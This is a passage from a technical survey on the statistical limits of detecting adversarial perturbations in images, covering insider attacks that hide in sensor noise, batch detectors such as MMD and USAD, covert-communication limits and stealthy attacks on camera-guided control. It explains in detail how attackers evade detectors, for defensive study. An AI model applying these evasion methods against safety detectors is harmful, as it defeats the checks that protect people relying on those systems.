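For the image in the worked example, √n is 388, and the length of the noise varies from image to image by only about 0.7, so the transition from hidden to detectable is abrupt. The attacker can hide a change of length 772 in more than 99% of images, but at 780 the length test has false-alarm and miss rates of about 0.2% each. The boundary, 776, corresponds to 10 grey levels per value, or twice the noise level, whereas an attacker who does not see the noise first is detected at 0.65 grey levels.

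Few attackers would want to make so large a change, but Smirnov proves that an insider can also hide a change of any exact length R below that boundary. The insider replaces X with a random point that is at distance R from X and as far from zero as X is. Its length is unchanged and its direction is uniformly random, like that of Gaussian noise, so it has the same Gaussian distribution as X.

A change of 78 noise standard deviations, the length in the worked example, amounts to rotating the noise vector by about 11.5 degrees. This rotation is nearly the same as multiplying every noise value by 0.98 and adding fresh Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 grey level. The shrinkage removes as much energy as the fresh noise adds.

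Turning the noise in this way relies on the noise being Gaussian, but reflection works for any symmetric noise, including noise with heavy tails or correlated values. The attacker doesn't need to know the noise's level or shape, which puts a builder who doesn't know the distribution at a disadvantage.

### The width of the allowed set

Most attackers have fewer options. Mendelson and colleagues measure how much freedom a set T gives an insider by its scaled Gaussian width,

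w̄(T) = E sup ⟨X, t⟩/‖t‖²,

where ⟨X, t⟩ is the sum of the products of corresponding entries, the supremum runs over all t in T, and E averages over the noise. For each draw of the noise, the formula picks the allowed vector that lines up with it best. The ordinary Gaussian width has no division by ‖t‖². Mendelson and colleagues include it because short vectors are easier to hide and should count for more.

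Their general test, the proximity test, passes an input x if x is closer to zero than to any point in rT, which means that ⟨x, t⟩ < r‖t‖²/2 for every t in T.

The proof that it works is short. Suppose an attacked input X + rt passes. Then ⟨X, t⟩ + r‖t‖² is below r‖t‖²/2, so ⟨−X, t⟩ is above r‖t‖²/2, and the test would flag −X. Since −X has the same distribution as X, this happens no more often than a false alarm. A false alarm requires the quantity inside the average in w̄(T) to reach r/2, which is unlikely once r/2 is well above that average. In exact terms, if b is the length of the shortest vector in T and

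r ≥ 2w̄(T) + u/b,

then both error rates are below exp(−u²/8).

An attacker with few options gains little from seeing the noise. Suppose the insider can only add or subtract one known pattern. A test on the known-pattern sum then reaches 99% power at a 1% false alarm rate once the pattern is 5.15 noise standard deviations long. For an outsider with the same two options, the required length is 4.90.

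Mendelson and colleagues prove a matching lower bound for sets they call highly symmetric. If such a set contains a vector, it also contains every vector at least as long with nonzero entries in the same places. For these sets, if r is at most 2w̄(T) − u/b, every test has total error at least 1 − exp(−u²/8).

The attacker achieves this by reversing the signs of some of the noise values, chosen only by their absolute sizes. Given those sizes, the signs of Gaussian noise are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, and they remain so after the reversals.

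An attacker who can change at most s values of the image is a useful example. The best strategy is to reverse the s largest noise values, and the proximity test checks whether the sum of the s largest squares is abnormally high. The width is proportional to √(s ln(en/s)), where e is 2.718. Calculating the expected size of the largest values gives the actual limits for the image:

| Values changed | Longest change that can be hidden (noise standard deviations) | Grey levels per changed value |
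|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 46 |
| 100 | 73 | 37 |
| 1,505 (1%) | 226 | 29 |
| 15,053 (10%) | 514 | 21 |
| all 150,528 | 776 | 10 |

The test on the largest deviation nearly always catches an outsider who changes one value by 40 grey levels. But an insider can hide a change of about 46 levels by finding the largest noise, typically 23 levels from zero, and reversing its sign.

The lower bound also holds, in a slightly weaker form, for other independent, symmetric noise with a bounded range, even if the noise level differs from value to value. The upper bound holds for every noise distribution, provided that T contains −t whenever it contains t, but it becomes very loose. If the attacker can add any vector, it guarantees error rates below 10% only for changes of more than 100 grey levels per value. It guarantees error rates below 1% only for changes of more than 1,000 grey levels per value, which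 is more than an 8-bit image can represent.

High symmetry is also a strict condition, because a set that contains a faint pattern spread over the whole image must also contain patterns of equal length that put nearly all the change on one value. The usual limit on how far any single value may move rules out those patterns, so the theorem does not cover an attacker who moves every value by 1 grey level.

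### Moving every value by the same amount

Smirnov solves the case in which the attacker sees the noise before choosing whether to move each value up or down. The attacker must move every value by exactly *a* noise standard deviations.

Imagine the number line divided into bins of width *a*, centred on 0, ±*a*, ±2*a* and so on, and coloured alternately black and white, with black in the centre. Every permitted move takes a value from a black bin to a white one or from a white bin to a black one. The attacked values can have the same distribution as the clean ones only if black and white bins are equally probable. In Gaussian noise, the black bins are more probable by the small amount

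G(a) ≈ (4/π) exp(−π²/(2a²)).

At *a* = 0.2, the difference is about 3 × 10⁻⁵⁴.

The attacker's recipe assigns each value probabilities of moving up and down. Smirnov chooses these probabilities so that, on average, as many values move from x to x + *a* as from x + *a* to x, which leaves the distribution unchanged. Because of the imbalance between the colours, the recipe must leave a share G(a) of the values in place. An attacker who must move every value can follow the recipe only if it leaves none of the n values in place, which happens with probability (1 − G(a))ⁿ. The total error of any test is at least this probability, which in the worked example is only about 5 × 10⁻⁴⁹ below 1. An insider can therefore hide a change of 1 grey level at every value even when the builder knows the noise exactly.

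The detector can use the same bins. It counts the values in black bins, subtracts the number in white bins and flags the image if the result is negative. In a clean image, the expected result is nG(a), with a standard deviation of about √n. An attack moves every value in a black bin to a white bin and every value in a white bin to a black bin, so it reverses the sign of the result whatever directions the attacker chooses.

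For large n, Smirnov writes *a* = c/√(ln n). Hiding is then possible if c is below π/√2, and reliable detection is possible if c is above π. For n = 150,528, these boundaries correspond to *a* = 0.64 and 0.91 noise standard deviations, or 3.2 and 4.5 grey levels.

Both are limits as n grows, so they are only approximate for a single image. For changes of up to 0.54 noise standard deviations, the finite formula guarantees a total error of at least 0.99, but at 0.64 it guarantees only about 0.32. At 0.91, the bin test's error rates are still about 10% each, and reducing them to 1% requires a change of 0.96.

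The gap between the two boundaries probably comes from a weakness in the proof. Instead of leaving a few values in place, as the recipe does, the attacker could move them up or down at random. This disturbs the distribution so little that every test still has a total error of at least 0.99 at 0.64, by a chi-squared calculation like the earlier one for coin-tossing attackers. The same calculation shows that, as n grows, the attacker can hide for any c below π.

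Attackers seldom have to change every value. Smirnov proves that they can hide once they may leave slightly more than a share G(a) of the values unchanged. That share is only 0.9% for moves of 5 grey levels, but 37% for moves of 10.

The next table gives the smallest change, in grey levels per value, that a test detects with 99% power at a 1% false-alarm rate when the noise is known. It compares the insider with an outsider, whose changes become detectable at a far smaller scale, n^(−1/4), or about 0.05 noise standard deviations.

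| What the attacker may add | Outsider | Insider |
|---|---|---|
| One known pattern, with either sign | 0.063 | 0.066 |
| The same step at every value, up or down | 0.65 | 4.8 |
| Any pattern of a given length (average per value) | 0.65 | 10 |

In research on corrupted datasets, how much an attacker gains by seeing the data first also depends on the problem. The attacker replaces a small share of the observations, either before seeing them (an oblivious attacker) or afterwards (an adaptive one). *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026) argues that the two kinds of attacker are essentially equally strong when the task is to choose between two known distributions. *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (2023) finds that their strengths differ sharply when the task is to test a distribution's mean. *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*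 (2024) proves an equivalence in a general framework, but it lets the analyst collect more data to offset the adaptive attacker's advantage.

### A periodic test and the shape of the noise

The scaled Gaussian width can be far too pessimistic for sets that are not highly symmetric. Mendelson and colleagues give the example of all vectors of length 1 whose first entry is 1/2 or −1/2. The width is about √n, but the detector needs only the first value, which every attack moves by r/2.

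Mendelson and colleagues therefore define a focused width. Let S be a list of directions for the detector to check, containing −s whenever it contains s, such that every t in T has ⟨t, s⟩ ≥ 1 for at least one s in S. The focused width of T is the smallest ordinary Gaussian width of any such list. In the example, S can consist of plus and minus twice the first coordinate vector, so the focused width is at most 1.6. They prove that sufficiently large multiples of the focused width are always detectable. They conjectured that the detectability radius is never smaller than some fixed fraction of the focused width.

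Huang (2026), in *Focused Width in Adversarial Fake Detection*, disproves the conjecture with the set that Smirnov studied, in which every entry of t is plus or minus 1. Its focused width is √(2/π), or about 0.80, for every n. Huang's detector calculates

F(x) = cos(πx₁/r) + cos(πx₂/r) + … + cos(πxₙ/r)

and flags the input unless F is positive. Moving a value by r in either direction shifts its cosine by half a period and reverses its sign. Every attack therefore turns F into −F, as in the bin test.

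For clean Gaussian data, each cosine averages exp(−π²/(2r²)). Huang uses Hoeffding's inequality, a bound on sums of independent bounded variables, to show that the probability that F ≤ 0 is at most exp[−(n/2)exp(−π²/r²)]. The test therefore succeeds for r down to about π/√(ln n), while the focused width stays at 0.80. Their ratio grows at least as fast as √(log n), so no fixed fraction can work. Huang's explanation is that the focused width covers only tests along straight directions, whereas a detector may use any function of the data.

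This gap does not appear at the size of an ordinary image. For 150,528 values, Huang's bound on the detectability radius is 0.97, which is above the focused width. The bound falls below 0.80 only for inputs with more than about 25 million values, and reaches half that value only beyond 10²⁷ values. The result refutes the conjecture but hardly changes the limits for Gaussian camera noise.

The shape of the noise matters much more. For independent Laplace noise, whose density has a sharp peak at zero, Huang proves that the ratio grows at least as fast as n^(1/4). If the noise again has a standard deviation of 5 grey levels, the periodic test has error rates of at most 10% for changes above 0.83 grey levels (0.166 standard deviations). For the worked example's change of 1 grey level, a Gaussian approximation gives about five in a million for each error rate. The attack that an insider can hide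 perfectly in Gaussian noise is therefore easy to detect in known Laplace noise with the same standard deviation.

This difference comes from the peak of the noise density. The average of cos(πx/r) measures how much of the density's structure repeats at the scale of the perturbation. Because a Gaussian density is so smooth, this average falls exponentially in 1/r² as r shrinks, but for a density with a corner it falls only in proportion to r². A builder setting a false-alarm threshold mostly worries about the tails of the noise, but the fine detail near the centre matters against an attacker who sees the noise first.

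Camera noise rarely has such detail, because it is the sum of several sources. Adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of just 1 grey level to Laplace noise rounds off the corner. The average cosine then shrinks by a factor of about 140, and the clean value of F drops from 4.4 standard deviations above zero to about 0.03.

The periodic test also depends on an accurate zero point. For steps of 1 grey level, an error of half a grey level in the zero point brings the average of F to zero, and an error of a full grey level makes the test flag clean images and pass attacked ones. Uncertainty about the noise strength matters less, because F averages above zero for Gaussian or Laplace noise of any strength. The test therefore doesn't have the kind of SNR wall that limits the energy test.

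An attacker can also avoid the test by changing slightly fewer values. Smirnov's recipe works for Laplace noise too, and for steps of 1 grey level it leaves about 1% of the values unchanged. An insider who is allowed to leave those values unchanged can hide the other 99% of the changes from every test.

### From independent noise to photographs

Photographs differ from these models in ways that could help the detector. Neighbouring pixels depend on each other, and an attack can disturb that dependence even if it leaves the distribution of each pixel's value unchanged.

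Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Detection based Defense against Adversarial Examples from the Steganalysis Point of View*, detected attacks this way, using methods designed to find messages hidden in images. Without a clean copy to compare with, their detectors model how the difference between two adjacent pixels predicts the next difference. On ImageNet photographs with FGSM changes of 2 grey levels, they correctly classified about 94% to 98% of both clean and attacked images. *GreedyFool* (2020) reports a detection rate above 99% for one of the same feature sets against an iterative version of FGSM limited to 1 grey level.

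These results are consistent with Smirnov's theorem because the attackers were trying only to fool a classifier. *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations* (2017) notes that an attacker who sees the data could choose irregular changes that are hard to detect, but that the attacks it tested apparently did not. *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (2021) later defeated one of the pixel-dependence detectors with an attack designed against it.

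An attacker who sees the noise first but ignores the dependence between its values can be detected. For example, suppose the noise in each pair of neighbouring values has a correlation of 0.5, and the attacker applies Smirnov's recipe to every value separately, with steps of 1 grey level. Each value keeps its Gaussian distribution, but the correlation within pairs falls to about 0.48. Over 75,264 pairs, this is a shift of about 7 standard deviations, which a detector that uses the true correlation would easily detect.

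An insider who also knows the correlation can avoid this by shrinking all the noise by 2% and adding fresh noise with the same correlation. The steps then vary in size, but their average length is unchanged and the result has exactly the distribution of clean noise. Reflection would also work, without knowing the correlation, but it would fail where the noise is asymmetric, as shot noise is in very dark parts of a scene.

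The attacker also needs to separate the noise from the scene. The models assume that the insider sees the noise X itself, but someone with a single file sees only the sum of the noise and the scene. If the camera and scene are still, the attacker can estimate the scene from other frames, and the accuracy required depends on the size of the change. The attacker would have to average about 11,000 frames, or six minutes of video at 30 frames a second, to reflect the noise well enough to keep the energy test's shift to 0.1 standard deviations. One other frame is enough for the much smaller change in the worked example. There the attacker shrinks the estimated noise by 2%, so only 2% of the estimate's error enters the file, and the energy test's shift is about 0.11 standard deviations.

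### Hiding a change that also fools a model

The theorems establish how large a change an insider can hide, but not whether that change would make a model err, so even a perfectly hidden change may be harmless.

Consider one scene and one model. Let e₀ be the probability that the model errs when the scene carries ordinary noise, and e₁ the probability that it errs after the attack. "The model errs" is an event that depends only on the image, so its probability under the two distributions can differ by at most their total variation distance:

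e₁ − e₀ ≤ TV.

If the attacked noise has exactly the same distribution as clean noise, TV is zero and the model makes errors no more often than before the attack. This is true of the reflected noise, even though reflection changes each value by 10 grey levels on average. It is also true of the random turn and, up to a negligible error, of Smirnov's recipe.

The inequality also means that an attack that greatly raises the model's error rate can be detected. Suppose ordinary noise makes the model err on 1% of images of this scene, and an attack raises the rate to 90%. TV is then at least 0.89, so some test has a total error of at most 0.11. A builder with the clean image can run such a test by giving the model both versions and flagging the image if the answers differ, assuming the model is right about the clean one. An attacker can avoid detection most of the time only by fooling the model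 rarely. Someone who alters 5% of the images keeps the total error of every test at 0.95 or above, but can raise the model's error rate by at most 5 percentage points.

*On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* (Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues, 2017) makes a related argument for whole classes of inputs. The adversarial examples of a class must have a different distribution from the data the model learned that class from, because otherwise the model would classify them correctly. A statistical test with enough examples can detect the difference. In the paper's experiments, about 50 adversarial examples were often enough. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that such a test cannot pick out a single altered input.

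Their argument compares inputs of one class, but a deployed detector is not given the true class, and an attacker can exploit this. Suppose a camera records two kinds of scene equally often, and they differ only by a faint pattern. In one kind, the pattern adds half a grey level to some values and subtracts half a grey level from the rest. In the other, the signs are reversed. With noise of 5 grey levels, a model that uses the pattern separates the two kinds almost perfectly. An attacker who changes every value by 1 grey level can turn each kind into the other. The model then misclassifies practically every image, but the overall distribution of images stays the same, so no detector can identify the attack without the clean image or the true label.

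Photographs offer more evidence than this example. A photograph of a panda altered by 1 grey level per value still looks like a panda, so a detector could look for a mismatch between the visible content and the faint features that changed the model's answer. The strength of this evidence depends on the joint distribution of visible content and faint features in clean photographs, which nobody knows. Mendelson and colleagues, Smirnov, and Huang leave the model out of their analyses. No published theorem appears to limit how well an attacker can both fool the model and hide from a detector that lacks the clean image.

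## Combining many inputs

A detector can pool the scores of many inputs, so it may catch an attack that hardly affects any one of them. Unless stated otherwise, the attacker is again an outsider and the builder knows the noise distribution.

### How evidence adds up

Suppose each input gives the detector one score with a standard deviation of 1, and an attack raises the mean score from 0 to d. The average of n independent scores has a standard deviation of 1/√n. An attack on every input raises that average by d, which is d√n standard deviations.

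For error rates of 5% each, the threshold must lie 1.645 standard deviations above the clean mean and 1.645 below the attacked mean. The total shift must therefore be 3.29, which requires

n = (3.29/d)².

For d = 0.2, this is about 271 inputs. An attacker who halves the shift forces the detector to collect four times as many.

Perturbing only some of the inputs has the same effect. If a share f of them is perturbed and the detector doesn't know which, the average rises by only fd. With f = 1% and d = 0.2, a test of the mean needs about 2.7 million inputs, or 25 hours of video at 30 frames a second if every frame counts as independent. No other test could do much better, because the chi-squared divergence per input, f²(exp(d²) − 1), is only about 2% more than the f²d² that the test of the mean uses.

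If an attack affects few inputs but shifts their scores strongly, counting high scores detects it with fewer inputs than testing the mean. For example, if the attack shifts 1% of the scores by 4 standard deviations, a test of the mean needs about 7,300 inputs. Counting scores more than 3 standard deviations above the clean mean needs only about 800, because clean inputs rarely score that high.

The number of attacked images a detector needs also depends on whether the attacker reuses a pattern. When each value in the worked example changes by 0.1 grey levels, the energy test has a shift of 0.11 per image. For 5% error rates, the detector needs about 900 attacked images if the attacker draws new random signs for every image, but only 30 if the pattern stays the same. With a repeated pattern, the detector can average the deviations across all the images before squaring them. Averaging shrinks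 the noise but preserves the pattern, so the shift grows in proportion to the number of images, n, instead of √n.

These calculations assume that the builder knows the mean clean score. If the builder has to estimate it from m clean inputs, the test compares two averages, and the effective number of inputs is nm/(n + m), which never exceeds m. With fewer than 271 clean inputs, the builder therefore cannot reach 5% error rates for a shift of 0.2, however many new inputs arrive.

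### Why video frames count for fewer

Unless the detector can subtract the scene, the scores of neighbouring video frames tend to be high or low together, so averaging them removes less of the variation than averaging independent scores would.

Suppose neighbouring scores have a correlation of φ, which falls to φ² for scores two frames apart, φ³ for three, and so on. In a long video, n frames then provide about as much evidence of a steady attack as n(1 − φ)/(1 + φ) independent inputs. With φ = 0.9, it takes 19 frames to match one independent input, so the detector needs about 5,100 frames instead of 271, or nearly three minutes of video. If the builder ignores the correlation and sets a threshold for 5% false alarms, the actual false alarm rate is about 35%.

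A correlation that never fades is worse, even if it is small. If every score in a recording shares one random offset with a standard deviation of 0.1, averaging can't remove that offset. The shift of 0.2 then never exceeds two standard deviations, so the detector can't get its false-alarm and miss rates both below about 16%, however many frames it averages.

Correlation helps the detector when the attack changes faster than the scene. If φ is 0.9 and the attack appears in every second frame, the detector can compare each frame with its neighbours. It then needs only about 60 frames, provided that the frames that might carry the attack are known.

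### Hidden radio transmission

Researchers in covert communication have studied this accumulation of evidence in the most detail. A sender transmits to a receiver while an observer listens to the same channel and tries to tell a weak signal from noise. The sender corresponds to the attacker, and the observer to the detector.

Let θ be the ratio of signal power to noise power, and suppose the signal itself looks like Gaussian noise. The transmission then multiplies the variance of each received value by 1 + θ. Yu and colleagues give the KL divergence over n uses of the channel as

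KL = (n/2)[θ − ln(1 + θ)],

which is at most nθ²/4. By Pinsker's inequality, TV is at most θ√(n/8). A sender who wants to keep the observer's total error at 1 − δ or above can therefore use a power ratio of

θ = δ√(8/n).

The receiver, with the same noise level as the observer, can decode up to about (n/2)log₂(1 + θ) bits, which is close to nθ/(2 ln 2) for small θ. Substituting the permitted power gives

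bits ≈ δ√(2n)/ln 2.

Under this square-root law, a sender who must stay hidden over n channel uses can send only on the order of √n bits. With δ = 0.1, a million uses carry about 204 bits, and four million carry about 408. The law assumes that the sender knows a lower limit on the observer's noise. Without such a limit, the length of the hidden message must grow even more slowly than √n, according to Yu and colleagues.

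The same calculation applies when an attacker perturbs a few frames in a long video. Suppose the frames are independent, and each attacked frame's score shifts by 0.2. The attacker can perturb about 329 of the 108,000 frames in an hour, at random times, and give the detector no more evidence than a single attacked frame would. In a full day, which has 24 times as many frames, the number rises only to about 1,600.

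### When the observer is unsure of the noise

An observer who doesn't know the noise power exactly can't reliably detect a signal below the SNR wall. A sender who stays below the wall can keep the same power at any transmission length n, so the message can grow in proportion to n instead of √n. He, Yan and colleagues (*On Covert Communication with Noise Uncertainty*, 2016) credit this finding to Lee and colleagues but argue that it greatly overstates how well the sender can hide.

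They object to the earlier analysis's worst-case assumption that, whatever threshold the observer chose, the noise would be at the level that made detection hardest. This assumption is cautious for an observer who must not miss a transmission, but it is the most optimistic one possible for a sender who wants to hide.

He and colleagues instead average the observer's total error over the possible noise levels. In one of their models, the noise power lies between σ²/ρ and ρσ², with its logarithm spread evenly over that range. They let the observer collect unlimited data, so that for any particular noise level the total error is 0 if the threshold lies between the noise power and the combined power of signal and noise, and 1 otherwise. The observer's best threshold is the signal power plus σ²/ρ. To keep the average total error at 1 − δ or above, the signal power must not exceed

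(ρ^(2δ − 1) − 1/ρ)σ².

The table applies these results to an observer who knows the noise standard deviation exactly or to within 1%. In each case, δ is 0.1 and the receiver's noise has the nominal power σ².

| Observer's knowledge of the noise | Power ratio θ at 1 million uses | Bits in 1 million uses | Bits in 4 million uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.00028 | 204 | 408 |
| Within 1%, average over noise levels | 0.0039 | 2,800 | 11,300 |
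| Within 1%, worst case for the observer | 0.0398 | 28,000 | 113,000 |

Averaging cuts the permitted power to about a tenth of the worst-case figure but does not restore the square-root law. For any fixed δ, the message still grows in proportion to n. But the rate falls towards zero as δ does, so a sender who wants to be almost perfectly hidden gains little from the observer's uncertainty. Under averaging, a sender who transmits just below the wall is almost always detected, because the noise is seldom at the one level that hides the signal.

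He et al. also consider noise power that follows a bell curve in decibels, with no upper or lower limit. Under the worst-case measure, the sender could then use unlimited power and still count as hidden, whereas the average measure gives a finite power limit.

Likewise, an attacker who doesn't know a camera's noise level can't rely on the worst case, and has to stay well below the wall to have a good chance of escaping detection. An attacker might also increase the uncertainty. Radio users can do this by deliberately generating interference, as He and colleagues mention, and someone who controls a scene's lighting could perhaps do something similar to a camera.

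### Other noise and better predictions

In *Covert Communication Over Additive-Noise Channels*, Bouette, Luzzi and Wang (2024) extend the square-root law beyond Gaussian noise to independent additive noise with nearly any density p, provided that the observer knows p. They assume that the receiver and the observer have the same noise, and that the sender and receiver share a long enough secret key.

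The sender hides best by making the received values follow a slightly flattened version of the noise density, proportional to p^(1 − γ) for a small γ. Let V be the variance of ln p(Z), where Z is the noise. Flattening costs about γ²V/2 in KL divergence per use and carries about γV of information, measured in natural units (1 unit is 1.44 bits). If the total divergence may not exceed Δ, each use can spend Δ/n, and the message is at most about

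√(2VnΔ)

natural units long. Bouette and colleagues prove that no code can beat this limit as n grows, and that some codes reach it if the noise meets further conditions.

For Gaussian noise, V is 1/2, and with Δ = 0.02 the formula gives the same 204 bits per million uses as before. For Laplace noise, V is 1, so the limit rises to about 290 bits. For noise spread evenly over a fixed interval, V is 0, and hidden transmission is impossible because any signal would sometimes push a value outside the interval. The shape of known noise therefore affects how much a sender can hide but not the growth with √n, which can change when the noise is uncertain.

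An observer may also be able to predict part of what arrives. Ahmadi, Deppe and colleagues (2026), in *Square-Root Law for Covert Communication with Warden-Favorable Side Information*, study a hidden signal on top of public transmissions. The observer uses all available information about the public part, subtracts the best estimate and tests what is left. The square-root law still holds, and the permitted signal power is about

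2σ₀²√(Δ/n),

where σ₀² is the variance of the remainder when there is no hidden signal. It combines the observer's receiver noise with the error in the estimate.

Similarly, if a camera detector estimates the clean scene with an error of 5 grey levels per value, independent of the sensor noise of 5, the variance of what remains after subtracting the estimate doubles from 25 to 50. The attacker can then double the power of the perturbation, making changes about 1.4 times as large, without becoming easier to detect.

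When the variance of the remainder changes over time, the hardest signal to detect has power at each moment proportional to the square of the variance at that moment. Applied to an image, this rule would make changes four times as large where the noise standard deviation is twice as high. Ahmadi and colleagues require the remainder to be Gaussian with a known variance. They exclude persistent uncertainty about that variance because such uncertainty would bring back the SNR wall.

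### Comparing batches of images

Detectors for streams of images usually compare a batch of incoming images with a reference set of clean ones. For years, the standard measure was the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It starts from a kernel, a function k(x, y) that is high when two images are similar. With x and x′ drawn from the clean images and y and y′ from the incoming ones,

MMD² = E k(x, x′) + E k(y, y′) − 2E k(x, y).

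If the two groups have the same distribution, similarity within each group equals similarity between them, and the result is zero. For suitable kernels, it is zero only in that case.

A permutation test sets the threshold. The detector pools the two groups, splits them at random into groups of the original sizes, and recalculates the MMD. It repeats this many times and flags the batch if the original MMD exceeds 95% of the recalculated values. This keeps the false-alarm rate at 5% if clean images are exchangeable.

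In 2017, Grosse and colleagues used a test with a Gaussian kernel, which depends on the distance between two images' pixel values. The test often needed only about 50 adversarial examples, but Carlini and Wagner found the same year that it failed on CIFAR-10 with this kernel.

A simple calculation suggests why. Suppose two clean photographs typically differ by 80 grey levels per value, so their average squared difference is 6,400. If the attacker changes every value by 8 levels with random signs, the average squared difference rises to 6,464 between a clean and an attacked photograph, and to 6,528 between two attacked ones. These increases are small, and they nearly cancel in the MMD formula because 6,400 + 6,528 equals twice 6,464.

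Gao, Liu and colleagues (2021) reproduced the failure in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks* and made three changes to the test. One was to calculate the kernel from a classifier's internal features, which an attack disturbs much more than it disturbs the pixels. Another was to tune the kernel's parameters to maximize the test's estimated power, which earlier studies had neglected to do.

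The third change corrects for dependence between observations. An ordinary permutation test on dependent data, such as several adversarial images made from one photograph, gives false alarms more often than the chosen 5% of the time. Gao and colleagues replaced the shuffling with a wild bootstrap, which multiplies the observations by random numbers that are correlated from one observation to the next. In their experiments, this brought the false-alarm rate back to its target. A video detector would need a similar correction.

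### USAD

Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *USAD*, found that MMD needs large batches because it mainly measures whether the average position of the features has moved. Their method, USAD, combines two other statistics:

- Variance discrepancy compares how widely the features spread within the batch and within the reference set.
- Perturbation-based covariance discrepancy adds random Gaussian noise to each image 200 times and records how the features vary together. It then compares these patterns of variation between the two groups.

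The second statistic reflects how adversarial images tend to lie close to the boundary between two classes, where small disturbances have larger effects. USAD weights the two statistics according to how they vary together on clean images, and a permutation test sets the threshold for a 5% false alarm rate.

When all the images in a batch carried a PGD attack of 4 grey levels, USAD flagged nearly every batch of 10 CIFAR-10 images. The best competing MMD method flagged 75% of batches of 10. Gao and colleagues' test flagged 29% of batches of 10 and 83% of batches of 50.

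Weaker attacks are harder to detect. The table gives USAD's power against them for batches of 50 inputs, all of which were attacked. The models are two convolutional ResNet networks and a vision transformer, ViT-B-16.

| Dataset and model | Attack | 1 grey level | 2 levels | 4 levels | 8 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | FGSM | 81% | 84% | 99% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | PGD | 66% | 93% | 100% | 100% |
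| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | FGSM | 14% | 31% | 97% | 100% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | PGD | 22% | 81% | 99% | 100% |
| ImageNet, ViT-B-16 | FGSM or PGD | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

An FGSM attack of 1 grey level is close to the worked example, where the energy test practically always detects the attack in a single image. With ResNet-50 features, USAD detects it in only 14% of batches of 50 images. A detector can therefore lose much of its power without the clean image, but the perfect result with ViT-B-16 shows that the right features can recover much of it. The figures for weak attacks also depend on the set-up. In another CIFAR-10 experiment, with a five-step PGD attack and 100 reference images, the power was 80% at 1 grey level and 78% at 2.

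USAD was less reliable when few images carried an attack. The next table shows how often it flagged CIFAR-10 batches in which a small share of images carried a strong PGD attack of 8 levels. The reference set always contained 100 clean images.

| Share attacked | Batch of 50 | Batch of 200 | Batch of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | 89% | 96% |
| 5% | 15% | 32% | 40% |
| 2% | 5% | 9% | 11% |
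| 1% | none attacked | 6% | 7% |

When 1% of the images were attacked, USAD's detection rate was hardly higher than its false-alarm rate. Zhou and colleagues show that detecting half the share of attacked images requires about four times the effective sample size, which matches the calculation for a test of the mean. The small reference set of 100 images also limited the benefit of larger batches. By the formula nm/(n + m), increasing the number of incoming images from 50 to 1,000 raises the effective sample size only from 33 to 91, and it can never exceed 100.

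Combining the two statistics, as USAD does, sometimes reduced power. With 10 attacked images in a batch of 50 and a PGD attack of 4 levels, variance discrepancy alone flagged 78% of batches, while USAD flagged 35%. USAD was much stronger than variance discrepancy alone against an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the detector. A version of PGD that also minimized the detector's statistic reduced variance discrepancy's power on batches of 10 from 100% to 19%, while USAD's power was still 82%. USAD did worse against an adaptive version of the Carlini-Wagner attack, flagging only 45% of batches of 50.

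Zhou and colleagues also tested USAD on clips of human actions from the UCF101 video dataset. It detected attacks in 81.5% of 65 videos, using 40 frames from each, with no false alarms on pairs of clean clips. The test was small and included only two kinds of action, and the permutation test's guarantee does not cover dependent frames.

Any test for a difference between distributions can also flag harmless differences. Zhou and colleagues measured how often this happens using CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of clean photographs intended to match CIFAR-10. Variance discrepancy flagged 9.75% of clean batches of 50, and the covariance statistic flagged 7.77%, compared with the intended 5%. When they raised the thresholds to allow only 1% false alarms on CIFAR-10.1, both statistics still caught more than 99% of batches with a PGD attack of 4 levels. They did not report this test for weaker attacks, which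 would be harder to distinguish from the harmless change.

Larger samples make the problem worse, because evidence of a harmless difference accumulates just as evidence of an attack does. If the difference in spread behaves roughly like a Gaussian shift, a false alarm rate of 9.75% with 50 incoming and 100 reference images would rise to about 80% with 1,000 and 2,000. Zhou and colleagues suggest testing whether the difference exceeds an acceptable range, not whether it is exactly zero. This would prevent such false alarms, but an attacker whose changes stay within the acceptable range could escape detection in a batch of any size.

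## Monitoring a camera-guided control system

When a camera guides a machine, each image affects how the machine moves, and therefore what the camera records next. A detector can use this by checking whether the images fit the machine's motion, but an attacker can also use it to make small errors in the images build up into a large error in the motion.

Khazraei and colleagues describe the control loop in *Attacks on Perception-Based Control Systems*. A learned perception model estimates part of the machine's state from the camera image, such as a car's distance from the centre of its lane. The controller sets the steering using this estimate, or the image itself, together with readings from other sensors. The car then moves, with some random disturbance, and the camera records the next image. An anomaly detector decides whether the whole sequence of estimates and readings so far is normal.

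### How small errors build up

The simulated car travels at 25 metres per second. At that speed, a heading error of 0.001 radians, or about 0.06 degrees, moves the car sideways at 2.5 centimetres per second. A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 85 centimetres to spare on each side, so it would cross the line after about 34 seconds. Normally the controller corrects the error long before then, but it can't if false images show the car in the centre of the lane.

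The other example, an inverted pendulum, fails much faster. It is a rod balanced upright on a pivot, and any tilt makes it tilt further. With the example's dimensions, a small tilt doubles about every 0.2 seconds without control, so a tilt of 0.001 radians would grow past 60 degrees in about 2 seconds.

A machine runs in open loop without a controller and in closed loop with one. The pendulum is unstable in open loop, but a good controller makes it stable in closed loop.

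### Two definitions of a stealthy attack

An attack is strictly stealthy if no detector, at any time, is more likely to raise an alarm during the attack than during normal operation. This happens exactly when the attacked and normal records have the same distribution, or equivalently, when the KL divergence between their distributions is zero.

In *Data-Injection Attacks in Stochastic Control Systems*, Bai, Pasqualetti and Gupta (2017) study linear machines and an attacker who replaces the controller's commands without knowing the noise. They prove that a strictly stealthy attacker cannot make the controller's predictions any less accurate, so an attacker who wants to do damage must accept some risk of detection. They call an attack ε-stealthy if, for any detector that keeps its miss rate below a fixed level, the false-alarm rate can fall no faster than exponentially at a rate of ε per time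 step as the record gets longer. This requires the KL divergence to grow by at most ε nats per step in the long run (a nat is the unit of KL divergence when using natural logarithms).

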